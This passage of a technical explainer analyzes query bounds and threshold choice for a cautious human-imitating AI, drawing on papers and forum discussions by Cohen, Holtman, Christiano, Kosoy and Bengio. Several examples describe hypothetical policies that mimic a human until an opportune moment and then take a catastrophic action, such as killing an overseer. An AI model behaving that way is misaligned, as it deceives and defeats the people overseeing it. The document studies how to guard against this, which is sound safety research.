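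4. Dividing out the excess turns R into a proper probability distribution. Its total KL divergence from the truth is at most ln(1/w), as in Solomonoff's result, plus 1/w for the division. Two further corrections, each at most 1/w in total, lead to the ordinary weighted average of the top n policies. The total squared error of that average is at most 6/w + 3. (When 1/w lies between about 6 and 29, the published calculation actually gives slightly more than this. Replacing the 3 by a 4, and so the 12 in s by a 16, corrects it.)

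5. The average of the top n policies combines the average of the top n − 1 with the nth policy, whose share is its ratio in the ranking. A policy with a share of 1% can be wrong by 0.5 and shift the average by only 0.005. To limit the error of the single policy, the proof has to divide by its share, which may be as small as α. Squaring makes this a factor of 1/α². For the policy in any one place, over the steps at which it is in the top set, the total squared error is at most (24/w + 12)/α².

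6. The lowest probability for an action may come from any place in the top set, and from a different place at each step. The proof simply adds the limits for all the places. There are at most 1/α of them, so the factor becomes 1/α³.

7. The human's probabilities sum to one, so θ is the sum, over all actions, of the human's probability minus the lowest one. The square of a sum of |A| numbers is at most |A| times the sum of their squares. For the learner that sees every decision, the expected sum of θ² is therefore at most s.

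8. For the imitator, only the queried steps count, because its hypotheses agree on everything else in the history, including its own actions and the environment's responses. Each θ² is therefore multiplied by θ, and the bound on squares becomes a bound on cubes.

The greatest loss relative to ordinary Bayesian prediction occurs in step 3, where the ratio itself multiplies the excess. The classic proof uses only the logarithm of such a ratio. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when n is 1, because with Poland and Hutter's switching policies, the most probable policy is wrong about 1/w times.

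Step 6 looks more wasteful because it counts the errors of every policy in the top set at every timestep, although θ depends on at most one policy for each action. Cohen and colleagues describe their proof of the bound as circuitous and do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

Cohen and colleagues regard the bound as effectively proportional to 1/w⁴, because the theorems about the imitator's behavior require α to be smaller than w. If α is always the same fraction of w, each additional bit in the human policy's description multiplies s by about 16 and the limit on queries in a fixed period by about 2.5. They call this dependence on w disappointing and a weakness of their approach. They say better rates might be possible, with or without further assumptions, and recommend the question for research.

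### From few queries to behavior like the human's

An imitator could also ask rarely because it had wrongly become confident, as in the example where only policy A remained. The other theorems therefore consider the case where the true policy always stays in the top set. The imitator then takes each action on its own with a probability no higher than the human's, and the differences add up to exactly θ, so a small θ means that the imitator is close to the human. Given that the true policy stays in the top set, the expected sum of the cubed differences is at most s/(1 − α/w).

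Small errors at each step may still add up to a very different course of events. To compare whole histories, Cohen and colleagues need a condition they call fairness, under which neither the environment nor the human responds to the record of who picked the earlier actions. A client who trusts an email less after learning that a machine wrote it violates the condition, and so does a person who becomes careless because the machine picks most of the actions. The human may still respond to the actions and observations themselves.

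Under fairness, the probability of any history is at most the product of the factors 1 + θ larger than it would be if the human acted throughout. The logarithm of 1 + θ is at most θ, so the expected logarithm of this product is limited by the expected number of queries. With allowances for the chance that the true policy drops out, this gives a limit on the KL divergence of the imitator's history from the human's over t steps:

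KL divergence ≤ t^(2/3) × s^(1/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

The total may grow forever, but the average per step tends to zero. The divergence is measured in the direction that matters for safety, since it would be infinite if the imitator could cause something the human never would. It can stay finite if the human sometimes does things the imitator never does.

The last theorem concerns rare events. Let B be an event in the first t steps that would have probability p if the human acted throughout. Let q be the probability that B happens with the imitator in place and that the true policy stays in the top set. For a fair environment and human,

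q ≤ t² × s / [ln(t² × s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) × s^(1/3)/(3 × p^(1/3)))]³.

The bound on q tends to zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³. Earlier theoretical work on imitation measured harm by a loss with a fixed maximum. This theorem doesn't require a maximum, so it applies to an event however bad it is.

The formula is easier to understand from its derivation. Each factor 1 + θ is at most e^θ, so a history in which the query probabilities add up to 20 is at most e^20, or 485 million, times more probable than under the human. If the sum never exceeded 20, an event with a chance of one in a trillion would stay below about one in 2,000. But the main theorem limits only an expected value. A bad event may happen in just those unusual histories in which the imitator keeps asking. Given an event of probability q, the expected sum of cubes may be as large as s/q instead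 of s, and the expected sum of the query probabilities as large as (t² × s/q)^(1/3). This leads to

q ≤ p × exp((t² × s/q)^(1/3)),

and solving for q gives the published theorem.

The published bound is weak even for short lists of policies. Since θ is at most one, each step can at most double the probability of a history, so q ≤ 2^t × p without any theorem about queries. The published bound is better than this only after about 3s/q steps. For the list of three policies, with an s of 23,000 and a q of 1%, that is about seven million steps. By then, either bound keeps q at 1% only if the event's probability under the human is below 10^(-2,000,000). The theorem improves the bound's growth over very long periods, where the exponent increases with t^(2/3) instead of t. If an event is impossible under the human, the rule of lowest probabilities alone keeps q at zero at any time.

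### Restraining an agent that seeks reward

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2025) uses the same rule for another purpose. The paper is about reinforcement learners whose reward imperfectly measures what people want. Developers often limit the KL divergence of such a learner's policy from a base policy that predicts human behavior, so that the two stay close.

This works poorly if the base policy is an ordinary Bayes mixture. The mixture gives some probability to actions the human would never take, because it can't rule them out, and the learner can seek out those actions. For any policy on the list, there is another that copies it until some new event occurs and then pursues reward. If the event and the reward function are simple, this second policy's program is only a little longer, so the mixture gives it only somewhat less weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that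 after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the mixture of little more than the description length of the event, the reward function and one further number. More human data tightens this restraint only slightly, because the simplest events that remain unprecedented become slightly more complex.

They also trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive feeling in a simulated student's replies. With a total KL limit of 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the model learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies earned a neutral score. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, and staying silent after that added little. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher 89% of the time. The base policy was an ordinary language model, so the result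 is evidence about the problem but does not test the remedy.

The remedy is to use a base policy that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any policy in the top set. If the true policy is in the top set, these probabilities never exceed the human's, so the learner's KL divergence from the base policy is at least as large as its divergence from the human. Limiting the divergence from the base policy therefore also limits the divergence from the human. If any policy in the top set gives an action probability zero, the learner can't take that action.

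But when the policies disagree strongly, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit, so the learner must be able to decline to act and ask a human. Cohen and colleagues cite the 2022 result that the sum of cubes is finite as an encouraging sign that such requests become rare, but they do not change that bound or prove a new one. The old theorem doesn't transfer directly, because it assumes a system that asks with exactly the leftover probability, while a reward-seeking learner may decline more often. They define the top set as before and suggest that an ensemble of models might help to approximate it. But where catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

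*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reverses the rule to build a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. It estimates an action's risk as the highest probability of harm that any theory in a top set assigns to it. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true theory's prior weight, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The guardrail rejects actions instead of handing them to a human, so the guarantee does not limit the number of queries.

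### Results from 2025 and 2026

No published result from these two years appears to tighten the bound on the sum of cubes. Several papers have better rates, but for different problems.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a reinforcement learner that calls a human or other mentor at step t with probability t^(-1/3). It makes at most about 1.5 × t^(2/3) of these calls in the first t steps, or 15,000 in the first million, and each lasts for a period that grows with the logarithm of t. The learner also yields control whenever its predicted reward falls below a threshold. The number of scheduled calls grows with the same power of t as the imitator's bound but has no factor of 1/w, because the schedule doesn't depend on disagreement between hypotheses. The bound on lost reward depends on the environment's prior weight only through the logarithm of its inverse.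 But the safety theorem covers only events with a simple description, and the learner need not act like its mentors in other respects.

Plaut and colleagues' learner decides for itself when to ask, and the fraction of steps on which it asks provably falls to zero. Their theorem assumes that the learner can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The main difficulty comes from the number of dimensions needed to measure similarity, rather than from prior weight. With n dimensions, their upper bound on lost reward grows as t^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). With ten dimensions this is about t^0.95, which is only slightly better than losing a fixed amount at every step.

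*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proves a bound for learners that can stop, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, as a bound proportional to description length would have to. The learner has recorded demonstrations from one environment and recordings without the expert's actions from another. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other fitting policies disagrees. The size of this set depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of policies. For deterministic policies and an error of ε, the number of recordings needed grows as the logarithm of the number of policies, divided by ε², up to smaller factors. The recordings have to be independent runs from a common starting point, and stopping ends a run. An imitator with a single history can't collect such recordings, and it has to continue after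 each query.

The learner in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) asks questions to identify a program, and its number of questions is at most about

(1/γ) × log2(1/(2v)) + 1,

where v is the prior weight of the true program and its equivalents, and γ is the least information, in bits, that the answer to any question is certain to provide. With 20 bits and a γ of one half, the limit is 39 questions. The learner chooses its questions, so it can look for ones that divide the remaining programs well. An imitator has to take situations as they come. If only one of a million equally probable programs predicts a different answer, the more likely answer provides just 0.0000014 bits. With a γ that small, the same formula allows about 14 million questions.

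## How should the threshold be set when the prior weight is unknown?

The imitator is guaranteed to resemble the human only while the true policy is in the top set. The probability that the true policy ever drops out is at most α/w, where α is the threshold and w is the true policy's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues prove this bound for any environment, and it doesn't depend on the number of policies or on how often the imitator asks the human. But whoever chooses α doesn't know w.

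### Why the true policy rarely drops out

The proof follows a single number, z, which is 1 divided by the true policy's posterior weight. It starts at 1/w.

1. When the imitator acts alone, no weights change, so z stays the same.
2. When the human answers a query with action a, Bayes' rule multiplies the true policy's weight by p(a)/m(a). As before, p stands for the true policy's probability and m for the Bayes mixture's. So z changes by the factor m(a)/p(a).
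3. The human picks a with probability p(a). The expected factor is therefore the sum of p(a) × m(a)/p(a) over the actions the human might take. This equals the sum of m(a) over those actions, which is at most one, so z never rises in expectation.
4. Let q be the probability that z ever reaches 1/α, and imagine freezing z when it does. The expected value of z is still at most 1/w. But z ends up at 1/α or more with probability q, so its expected value is at least q/α. Hence q/α ≤ 1/w, which means that q ≤ α/w.
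5. While z is below 1/α, the true policy's weight is above α. Its ratio in the ranking is at least as large as its weight, because the combined weight in the denominator is at most one. So the policy is in the top set.

In the earlier table of three policies, B is true and has a weight of 0.3, so z is 3.33. If the human accepts the offer, z rises to 4.11, and if the human declines, it falls to 2.17. The human accepts with probability 0.6, so z still averages 3.33. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares z to the price of a stock that earns nothing on average. Such a stock has at most a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, because otherwise an investor could buy it, sell it if it rose that far, and expect a profit.

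The same paper gives an example in which the limit is nearly exact. Suppose the true policy has a prior weight of 1% and there is only one other policy. The human accepts the first offer with a probability of 1% under the true policy and with certainty under the other. After that, the two policies always make the same predictions. If the human accepts the first offer, the true policy's weight falls to 0.000101 and stays there, so with an α of 0.000102 the true policy drops out. The probability that it drops out is therefore 1%, and the theorem's limit is 1.02%.

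The risk comes entirely from randomness in the human's behavior. If the human is deterministic, p(a) is 1 for every action the human takes, so no answer can lower the true policy's weight, and any α up to w is certain to keep that policy in the top set.

### What a safety margin costs

If α = w/k, the limit s on the expected sum of cubed query probabilities becomes

s = |A| × (k³/w³) × (24/w + 12) ≈ 24 × |A| × k³/w⁴

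for small w. Three of the four powers of 1/w come from α. The table compares three margins with the case α = w, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

| α | Probability that the true policy ever drops out, at most | Factor added to s | Factor added to the query limit for a fixed period | s for a 20-bit policy and two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w/10 | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 6 × 10^28 |
| w/100 | 1% | 1 million | 100 | 6 × 10^31 |
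| w/1,000 | 0.1% | 1 billion | 1,000 | 6 × 10^34 |

The limit on queries in a fixed period grows with the cube root of s, so it is proportional to k. Reducing the failure probability to a tenth therefore multiplies the query limit by ten.

### Ten billion policies

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman described a case where too large an α is fatal. A human works beside the machine and will smash it with a hammer if it does anything unexpected. Every wrong policy on the list is a planner with its own goal and an accurate model of the world, including the hammer. Its best plan is to do exactly what the human would do until the human is distracted, then kill the human, and all the wrong policies choose the same moment and the same action.

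Holtman put 10^10 policies of equal weight on the list. They all agree until the critical moment, so their weights remain equal and the nth policy in the ranking has a ratio of 1/n. If α is 10^(-4), the top set holds only 10,000 policies. An arbitrary tie-break decides which ones, so the true policy has about one chance in a million of being among them. If the true policy is left out, every policy in the top set gives the fatal action probability one, so θ is zero and the imitator kills the human without asking. If α is 10^(-11), the top set holds all 10^10 policies. The true policy then disagrees with the others, so θ is one, the imitator asks, and the human's answer eliminates every wrong policy at once.

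The main theorem's bound on queries holds for both values of α, so a low number of queries is not evidence that α is small enough.

Before working out these numbers, Holtman had asked whether the fall in queries meant that the true policy would probably drop out over time. Cohen replied that it didn't, because the timing of queries depends on what the harmful policies predict. Queries become rare, but whenever a harmful policy first departs from the human's behavior, it triggers a query if the true policy is still in the top set. A small enough α makes it as likely as one wants that the true policy stays there. Holtman then agreed that the method works in the example if α is below one divided by the number of policies.

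Another participant suggested that harmful policies might copy the human until they had crowded out the true policy. Cohen answered that "if alpha is low enough, this won't ever happen", and that if α is too high, it won't take long to happen. Copying doesn't increase a harmful policy's weight relative to the true policy's, because Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor while their predictions agree.

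Holtman also pointed out that later evidence doesn't correct the mistake. A dead human responds to every query by doing nothing. The policies that remain are those that predicted this, so the imitator would end up believing that the human had always meant to be killed.

### Guessing the prior weight

Cohen and colleagues leave designers to estimate w and say they can't offer general guidance because the answer depends entirely on the prior. With N equally weighted policies, w is 1/N. With a prior over programs, designers would need to know the length of a program that behaves exactly like the human, and nobody has such a program.

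*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note about the Bayesian oracle paper, argues that designers can't independently check that the true hypothesis has positive weight. That would require them to verify that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to provide. Setting α is harder still, because it requires a lower bound on that weight.

Suppose the designers estimate the description length and set α to a hundredth of the corresponding weight, so that the limit on the failure probability is 1% if the estimate is right. Each bit by which the estimate is too low doubles that limit, and at seven bits it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Each bit by which the estimate is too high halves the limit, but also doubles the query limit and multiplies s by eight. A margin of 100 covers an underestimate of up to six bits, and a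 margin of 1,000 covers up to nine. These margins are small for a program of a million bits, where an error of only 1% is 10,000 bits.

The designers could deliberately underestimate the prior weight. If the true policy takes 20 bits and they assume 30, the limit on the failure probability falls from 1% to about one in 100,000, but s rises about a billionfold to 6 × 10^40 and the query limit rises by a factor of 1,024.

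The actual number of queries may rise much less. When policies differ by fixed amounts, each answer provides a similar amount of evidence. A wrong policy drops out once its probability falls to about α times that of the true one, so the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In the travel agency example, α was 10^(-14), about two million times smaller than w/100. By this rough estimate, using the smaller α less than doubled the number of queries. It also kept some very improbable policies in the top set, including one that had less than one ten-trillionth of the weight after 1,000 steps of one run.

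With equal weights and a deterministic human, reducing α below w adds no queries, because the top set already contains every surviving policy. With a list of all programs, however, each halving of α can admit about as many new policies as the top set held before. If each new policy departs from the human at a different step, each can cause a separate query, so the number of queries can grow roughly in proportion to 1/α.

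For related learners that consult an adviser, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested in the same discussion that designers could tie unknown parameters to how far ahead the learner plans. The parameters eventually become right, but the guarantee no longer specifies when. The equivalent for the imitator would be to shrink α over time so that it eventually falls below w, whatever w is. The query bound for the first t steps then uses the smallest α reached so far. It guarantees that the share of queried steps tends to zero only if 1/α grows more slowly than the cube root of t. If α starts at 1 and the true policy has 20 bits, α reaches w only after more than 10^18 steps, and until then the true policy may be missing. Starting with a smaller α would shorten the wait, but designers would again have to guess w to choose it.

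### Running the top set

A small α also increases the computation needed for every decision, because the imitator has to compute the prediction of each policy in the top set, which can hold 1/α policies. For a 20-bit policy and an α of w/100, that is up to 105 million policies. If the designers assume 30 bits, it is up to 107 billion. The top set may not shrink as the imitator gains experience. In Holtman's example, it holds all 10^10 policies until the critical moment. The travel agency example avoided most of this computation because its unknown probabilities are independent, so 36 numbers describe the weights of all the policies.

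In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, raised the problem of how much computation a similar rule of Kosoy's would need. He expected efficient learning algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time rather than all of them. Kosoy thought such algorithms could probably consider several plausible hypotheses.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* warns that the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior weights. A sample of policies drawn according to their weights will rarely include one with a weight of one in a billion, yet that policy may be the only one that would avoid a fatal action.

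### The same cutoff in a guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* tests the rule for the top set in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each with a random subset of the same ten features. Some features add one point to an action's average reward and the others add nothing, but the agent doesn't know which. There are 2^10 = 1,024 theories about which features add a point, all with equal prior weight. The actual reward varies randomly around its average, and if it exceeds a fixed level, an explosion ends the episode. Episodes last at most 25 steps.

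A guardrail rejects an action if any theory in the top set gives it a probability of explosion above a limit C. If the guardrail rejects all ten actions, the episode ends. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for different values of α and C, and the results depended strongly on α.

- With α close to 1, the guardrail seldom rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more up to a point, but with C at 0.1 and a high α, early explosions began to reduce its reward.
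- With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. This was true even for the larger values of C.
- With α in between, the guardrail did about as well as one based on the Bayes mixture. It was sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and explosions.

The guardrail is extremely cautious at low α because a small enough α puts all 1,024 theories in the top set before any evidence arrives. One of these theories is that every feature adds a point, which gives an action with five features an average reward of 5. That exceeds the explosion level of about 4, so the guardrail rejects the action. Once it has rejected all ten actions, the episode ends and the agent learns nothing more. An imitator in the same position would ask its human and learn from the answer. Bengio and co-authors list excessive caution as an open problem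 and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior as a possible remedy.

They also measured how often the highest estimate in the top set was at least as high as the true risk, this time with actions chosen at random and nothing rejected. Here w is 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the estimate was still high enough much more often than guaranteed, but mostly because of the less dangerous actions. When the true risk of explosion was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it, so a good average across all actions doesn't show that α was well chosen.

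Later work from Bengio's group does not appear to settle how to choose the cutoff. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that can block an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds of harm from staying silent. This threshold applies to harm rather than to posterior weight, so the designers don't have to guess w. But the safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the true theory. Suppose a theory with 0.1% of the weight predicts certain harm and all the others predict none. The risk is 0.1% under the posterior, but 100% in the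 worst case over a top set that includes this theory.

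## Must the number of queries grow as one over the prior weight?

When α is a fixed fraction of the prior weight w, the main theorem's bound grows as 1/w⁴. A much smaller bound holds if the human and all the policies on the list are deterministic. Suppose the designers choose a floor f, delete every policy whose prior weight is below f, and have the imitator act only when all the remaining policies agree, as in the clerk example. Each query then eliminates at least one policy. Because the prior weights sum to one, at most 1/f policies have a weight of f or more. If f is no larger than w, the true policy is among them, and no answer contradicts it. The imitator therefore makes at most 1/f − 1 queries in total, and it never takes an action the human would not have taken.

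For a 20-bit policy and a floor equal to w, the limit is 1,048,575 queries. The limit doubles for each bit by which the designers set the floor too low.

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues also makes a finite number of queries in this case, but its cutoff is relative, so new policies can enter the top set as heavier ones drop out. A policy lighter than the true one enters only if it holds at least α times a combined weight that includes the true policy's, so its prior weight must be at least α × w. At most 1/(α × w) policies meet that condition, and each query eliminates at least one of them. With 20 bits and an α of w/100, this argument gives a bound of 1.1 × 10^14 queries, while the theorem's bound is 6 × 10^31.

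Neither count works for a human who chooses actions randomly, because the answers seldom rule a policy out. A forum post called *reliable prediction* describes a version for experts who predict in probabilities. The learner answers when all the experts with a good record give nearly the same probabilities. Otherwise it asks the human and scores the experts on the answer. According to the post, such guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

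### One dissenter at a time

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano gave an example in which even a deterministic human has to answer about 1/w queries. There are N hypotheses about the human, one of which is true, and N decisions, each potentially catastrophic. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, only one wrong hypothesis disagrees with the true policy. The imitator doesn't know in advance which decision is which.

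With N = 4, the example could describe a plant operator who opens a valve on exactly one of four days. There is one hypothesis for each possible day, and all four have equal weight. Opening the valve on the wrong day is catastrophic, and so is leaving it shut on the right day. Each morning, one hypothesis predicts that the operator will open the valve, and the others predict that it will stay shut. The imitator asks the operator whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree.

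| Day on which the operator opens the valve | Answers the imitator receives | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | 1 |
| 2 | shut, open | 2 |
| 3 | shut, shut, open | 3 |
| 4 | shut, shut, shut | 3 |

If the right day is the fourth, the first three answers eliminate every other hypothesis, so the imitator opens the valve without asking. Christiano counted N queries, but Cohen pointed out that the earlier answers make the last query unnecessary, which leaves N − 1.

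No safe rule can skip a query. Suppose the imitator has learned only that the valve stayed shut on day 1. Leaving it shut on day 2 without asking causes a catastrophe if the second hypothesis is true, and opening it without asking causes one if the third or fourth is true. All three hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, so a safe rule has to ask. The same argument applies to any N.

Accepting a small risk of catastrophe hardly reduces the number of queries. With a million days and a million equally probable hypotheses, an imitator that left the valve shut without asking on 1% of the days would have a 1% chance of catastrophe. To avoid asking on half of the days, it would have to accept a 50% chance.

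The example therefore shows that, without further assumptions about the hypotheses, a worst-case bound on queries cannot grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, as the bound on prediction error does. For N deterministic policies of equal weight, the worst case is exactly N − 1 queries.

For random humans, a large gap remains between 1/w and the theorem's 1/w⁴. Cohen conceded in reply to Christiano, "It's certainly no better than that, and the bound I prove is worse." In a random version of the example, the human's decisions are tosses of a fair coin. Each wrong policy in turn predicts a slightly biased coin until the human's answers remove it from the top set, and otherwise agrees with the true policy. A smaller bias takes longer to detect but lowers the query probability, and the two effects cancel in the sum of cubes. With an α of w/100, the sum is roughly 2.8/w. For 20 bits that is about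 three million, compared with the theorem's 6 × 10^31. The true worst case could be anywhere between these numbers.

Christiano also asked how many queries it would take to keep a catastrophe at most 1 + x times as probable as it would be under the human. He expected the number to grow at least as fast as 1/x as x shrinks, and Cohen doubted it could grow more slowly. Cohen thought the imitator could meet such a limit but hadn't proved it, and was 75% confident that the existing bound was weak because of the proof technique, not the algorithm.

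### What one permitted mistake would save

The imitator needs so many queries because it is never allowed to make a mistake. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that can answer "I don't know" but are also allowed a limited number of mistakes.

Permitting a single mistake can greatly reduce the number of queries. Suppose a learner has N deterministic hypotheses and two possible predictions. It makes the majority prediction if fewer than √N hypotheses disagree, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least √N hypotheses, so this can happen at most √N times. If a prediction is wrong, fewer than √N hypotheses survive, and from then on the learner says "I don't know" whenever any two differ. In total it says "I don't know" at most 2√N times. For a million hypotheses, that is at most 2,000 times,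 compared with up to about a million if no mistake is permitted.

But this learner always finds out when it has made a mistake, unlike an imitator that acts alone, which could cause a catastrophe with a single mistake.

### Would real hypotheses err one at a time?

Cohen called Christiano's example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. If the human first produces a paragraph of text, at least half of the policies heavier than the true one will probably have predicted something else, and that one answer rules those policies out. As long as each answer keeps ruling out at least half of the heavier policies that remain, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

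Cohen expected that if it ever stops, the remaining rivals would be harmful hypotheses, meaning policies that predict the human well until some moment and then predict a damaging action. The number of further queries would then depend on the prior weight of the harmful hypotheses relative to that of the true policy, rather than on w itself. Christiano replied that a theorem about queries is less useful if the conclusion depends mainly on an argument outside the theorem, and that this argument ought to be formalized. Cohen agreed, but suspected that the only way to formalize it might be to state the claim mathematically as an assumption.

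They also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected many harmful hypotheses to depart from the human's behavior at the same moment, because some moments offer much more influence over the world than others. One query would then eliminate all of them. Christiano thought a competent planner would avoid a moment at which the imitator was sure to ask. If there are two billion such planners and the human will answer only a billion queries, the chance of a query is at most one half at some of the two billion best moments. Christiano concluded that the loss would be at least half of what the two-billionth-best moment offers. Cohen objected that the imitator doesn't have to guess the moments in advance, because any departure triggers a query. Neither proved a theorem in the exchange.

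### Acting against a small minority

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that treats harmful hypotheses differently from merely mistaken ones. She sketched it for deterministic hypotheses and two possible actions, 0 and 1, under four assumptions about safety.

1. The true policy has a prior weight of at least δ, a number the designers know. They delete all lighter hypotheses at the start.
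2. All harmful hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε, which the designers also know.
3. A predictor that uses any part of the prior without harmful hypotheses is safe.
4. If some behavior is safe, querying the human instead of acting can't make it unsafe.

Before each decision, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise it queries the human. The imitator never rescales the weights, so the totals shrink as answers eliminate hypotheses.

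Cohen explained why this is safe under the assumptions. Removing all the harmful hypotheses would lower the leading total by at most ε. An action that leads by more than ε would therefore also win a vote among the harmless hypotheses alone, so it is safe by the third assumption. If no hypothesis predicts a different action, the true policy must predict this one too.

Kosoy estimated the number of queries at roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. It follows from what each answer removes.

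1. Let P be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses. The imitator queries only if the two camps differ by at most ε, so the heavier camp has at most (P + ε)/2. Whichever camp survives, the amount by which P exceeds ε falls by at least half.
2. P starts at no more than 1. After log2(1/ε) queries it is at most 2ε, and after log2(1/δ) queries it is less than ε + δ.
3. Each surviving hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so by then at most ε/δ of them are left. Every further query eliminates at least one, and the true policy always survives.

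The total is therefore at most log2(1/δ) + ε/δ − 1 when ε/δ is a whole number. If ε is 2^(-20) and δ is 2^(-30), Kosoy's estimate is 20 + 1,024 = 1,044 queries, and the bound from the more careful count is 1,053. An imitator that asked at every disagreement could need more than a billion. The table converts these limits into working time at the earlier rate of one query a minute, or 120,000 a year.

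| ε, with δ = 2^(-30) | ε/δ | Queries, at most | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(-25) | 32 | 61 | 1 hour |
| 2^(-20) | 1,024 | 1,053 | 2.2 days |
| 2^(-10) | about 1 million | 1,048,605 | 8.7 years |
| no tolerance for minorities | – | 1,073,741,823 | about 8,900 years |

Christiano agreed that the rule settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans. The rule is consistent with the valve example, where every wrong hypothesis is harmful and so ε is close to 1. No action can lead by that much, so the imitator still asks at every disagreement. The reduction in queries depends on the ratio ε/δ, which Christiano thought might be 2^100 or more.

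The rule also makes the imitation less faithful. In the earlier clerk example, eight refund limits from £10 to £80 each have a weight of 1/8. If ε is also 1/8, an imitator using Kosoy's rule pays a £15 claim without asking, because seven hypotheses predict payment and only one predicts refusal. If the clerk's real limit is £10, the imitator is wrong, and it may repeat the mistake on every later £15 claim. The third assumption makes such mistakes harmless but doesn't limit their number.

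### Random humans

Christiano expected the analysis to extend to humans whose actions are random, with on the order of (ε/δ)² queries, which is about a million for the ε and δ used above. In that case, harmful behavior could consist of small shifts in the probabilities of the human's actions. Christiano gave no derivation, but a square would not be surprising, because detecting a shift of size g in a probability takes on the order of 1/g² observations.

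Cohen was less sure that the extension would be easy, because probabilities between zero and one can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum, but did not know whether this would be a problem for Kosoy's rule.

It does cause a problem for the rule of lowest probabilities. In the earlier example with two random policies of equal weight, the imitator probably never stops asking, even though ε/δ is 1 if the wrong policy is harmful. A finite limit of order (ε/δ)² would therefore need a rule that ignores small enough disagreements, but these can add up. If the imitator ignores every shift that makes an action up to 1% more probable, a sequence of 1,000 actions can become about 21,000 times more probable than under the human's policy.

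### Harmless steps that add up to harm

In another comment, Kosoy also objected to assuming that the imitator is safe whenever it follows some harmless hypothesis, even if it follows a different one at each step. She called this "cheating", because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless hypothesis.

Suppose two doses of a drug a day are safe and three are not. Three equally weighted hypotheses each predict that a nurse will give two doses, at fixed times regardless of what the patient has already had: morning and noon, noon and evening, or morning and evening. At each of the three times, two hypotheses predict a dose and one doesn't. If ε is below 1/3, the imitator follows the majority every time without asking, so the patient gets three doses. Under each hypothesis, the nurse would have given only two.

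The third assumption in Kosoy's sketch, that the vote itself is safe, excludes such cases. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. Her alternative was to assume that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a description of the human's policy. An imitator that acts only when all the plausible policies agree needs neither assumption, as long as the true policy is among them.

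Kosoy also wrote that the fourth assumption "can and should be questioned". A driver who is asked a question mid-turn may not have time to answer. Christiano worried that many systems built this way might stop and wait for humans at once.

### Guarantees that assume something else

Two years earlier, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) analyzed an agent that seeks reward and can hand single actions to an advisor. The agent acts alone only if every hypothesis still under consideration gives the advisor some chance of taking the same action. Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and an advisor who never does irreversible damage and sometimes takes the best long-term action. The prior gives N hypotheses equal weight, so N takes the place of 1/w. Ignoring factors that don't depend on N, the theorem limits the number of delegations, averaged over the hypotheses, to the order of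 N × ln N. The limit that holds for each hypothesis is of order N³ × ln N, which grows slightly faster than the cube of 1/w.

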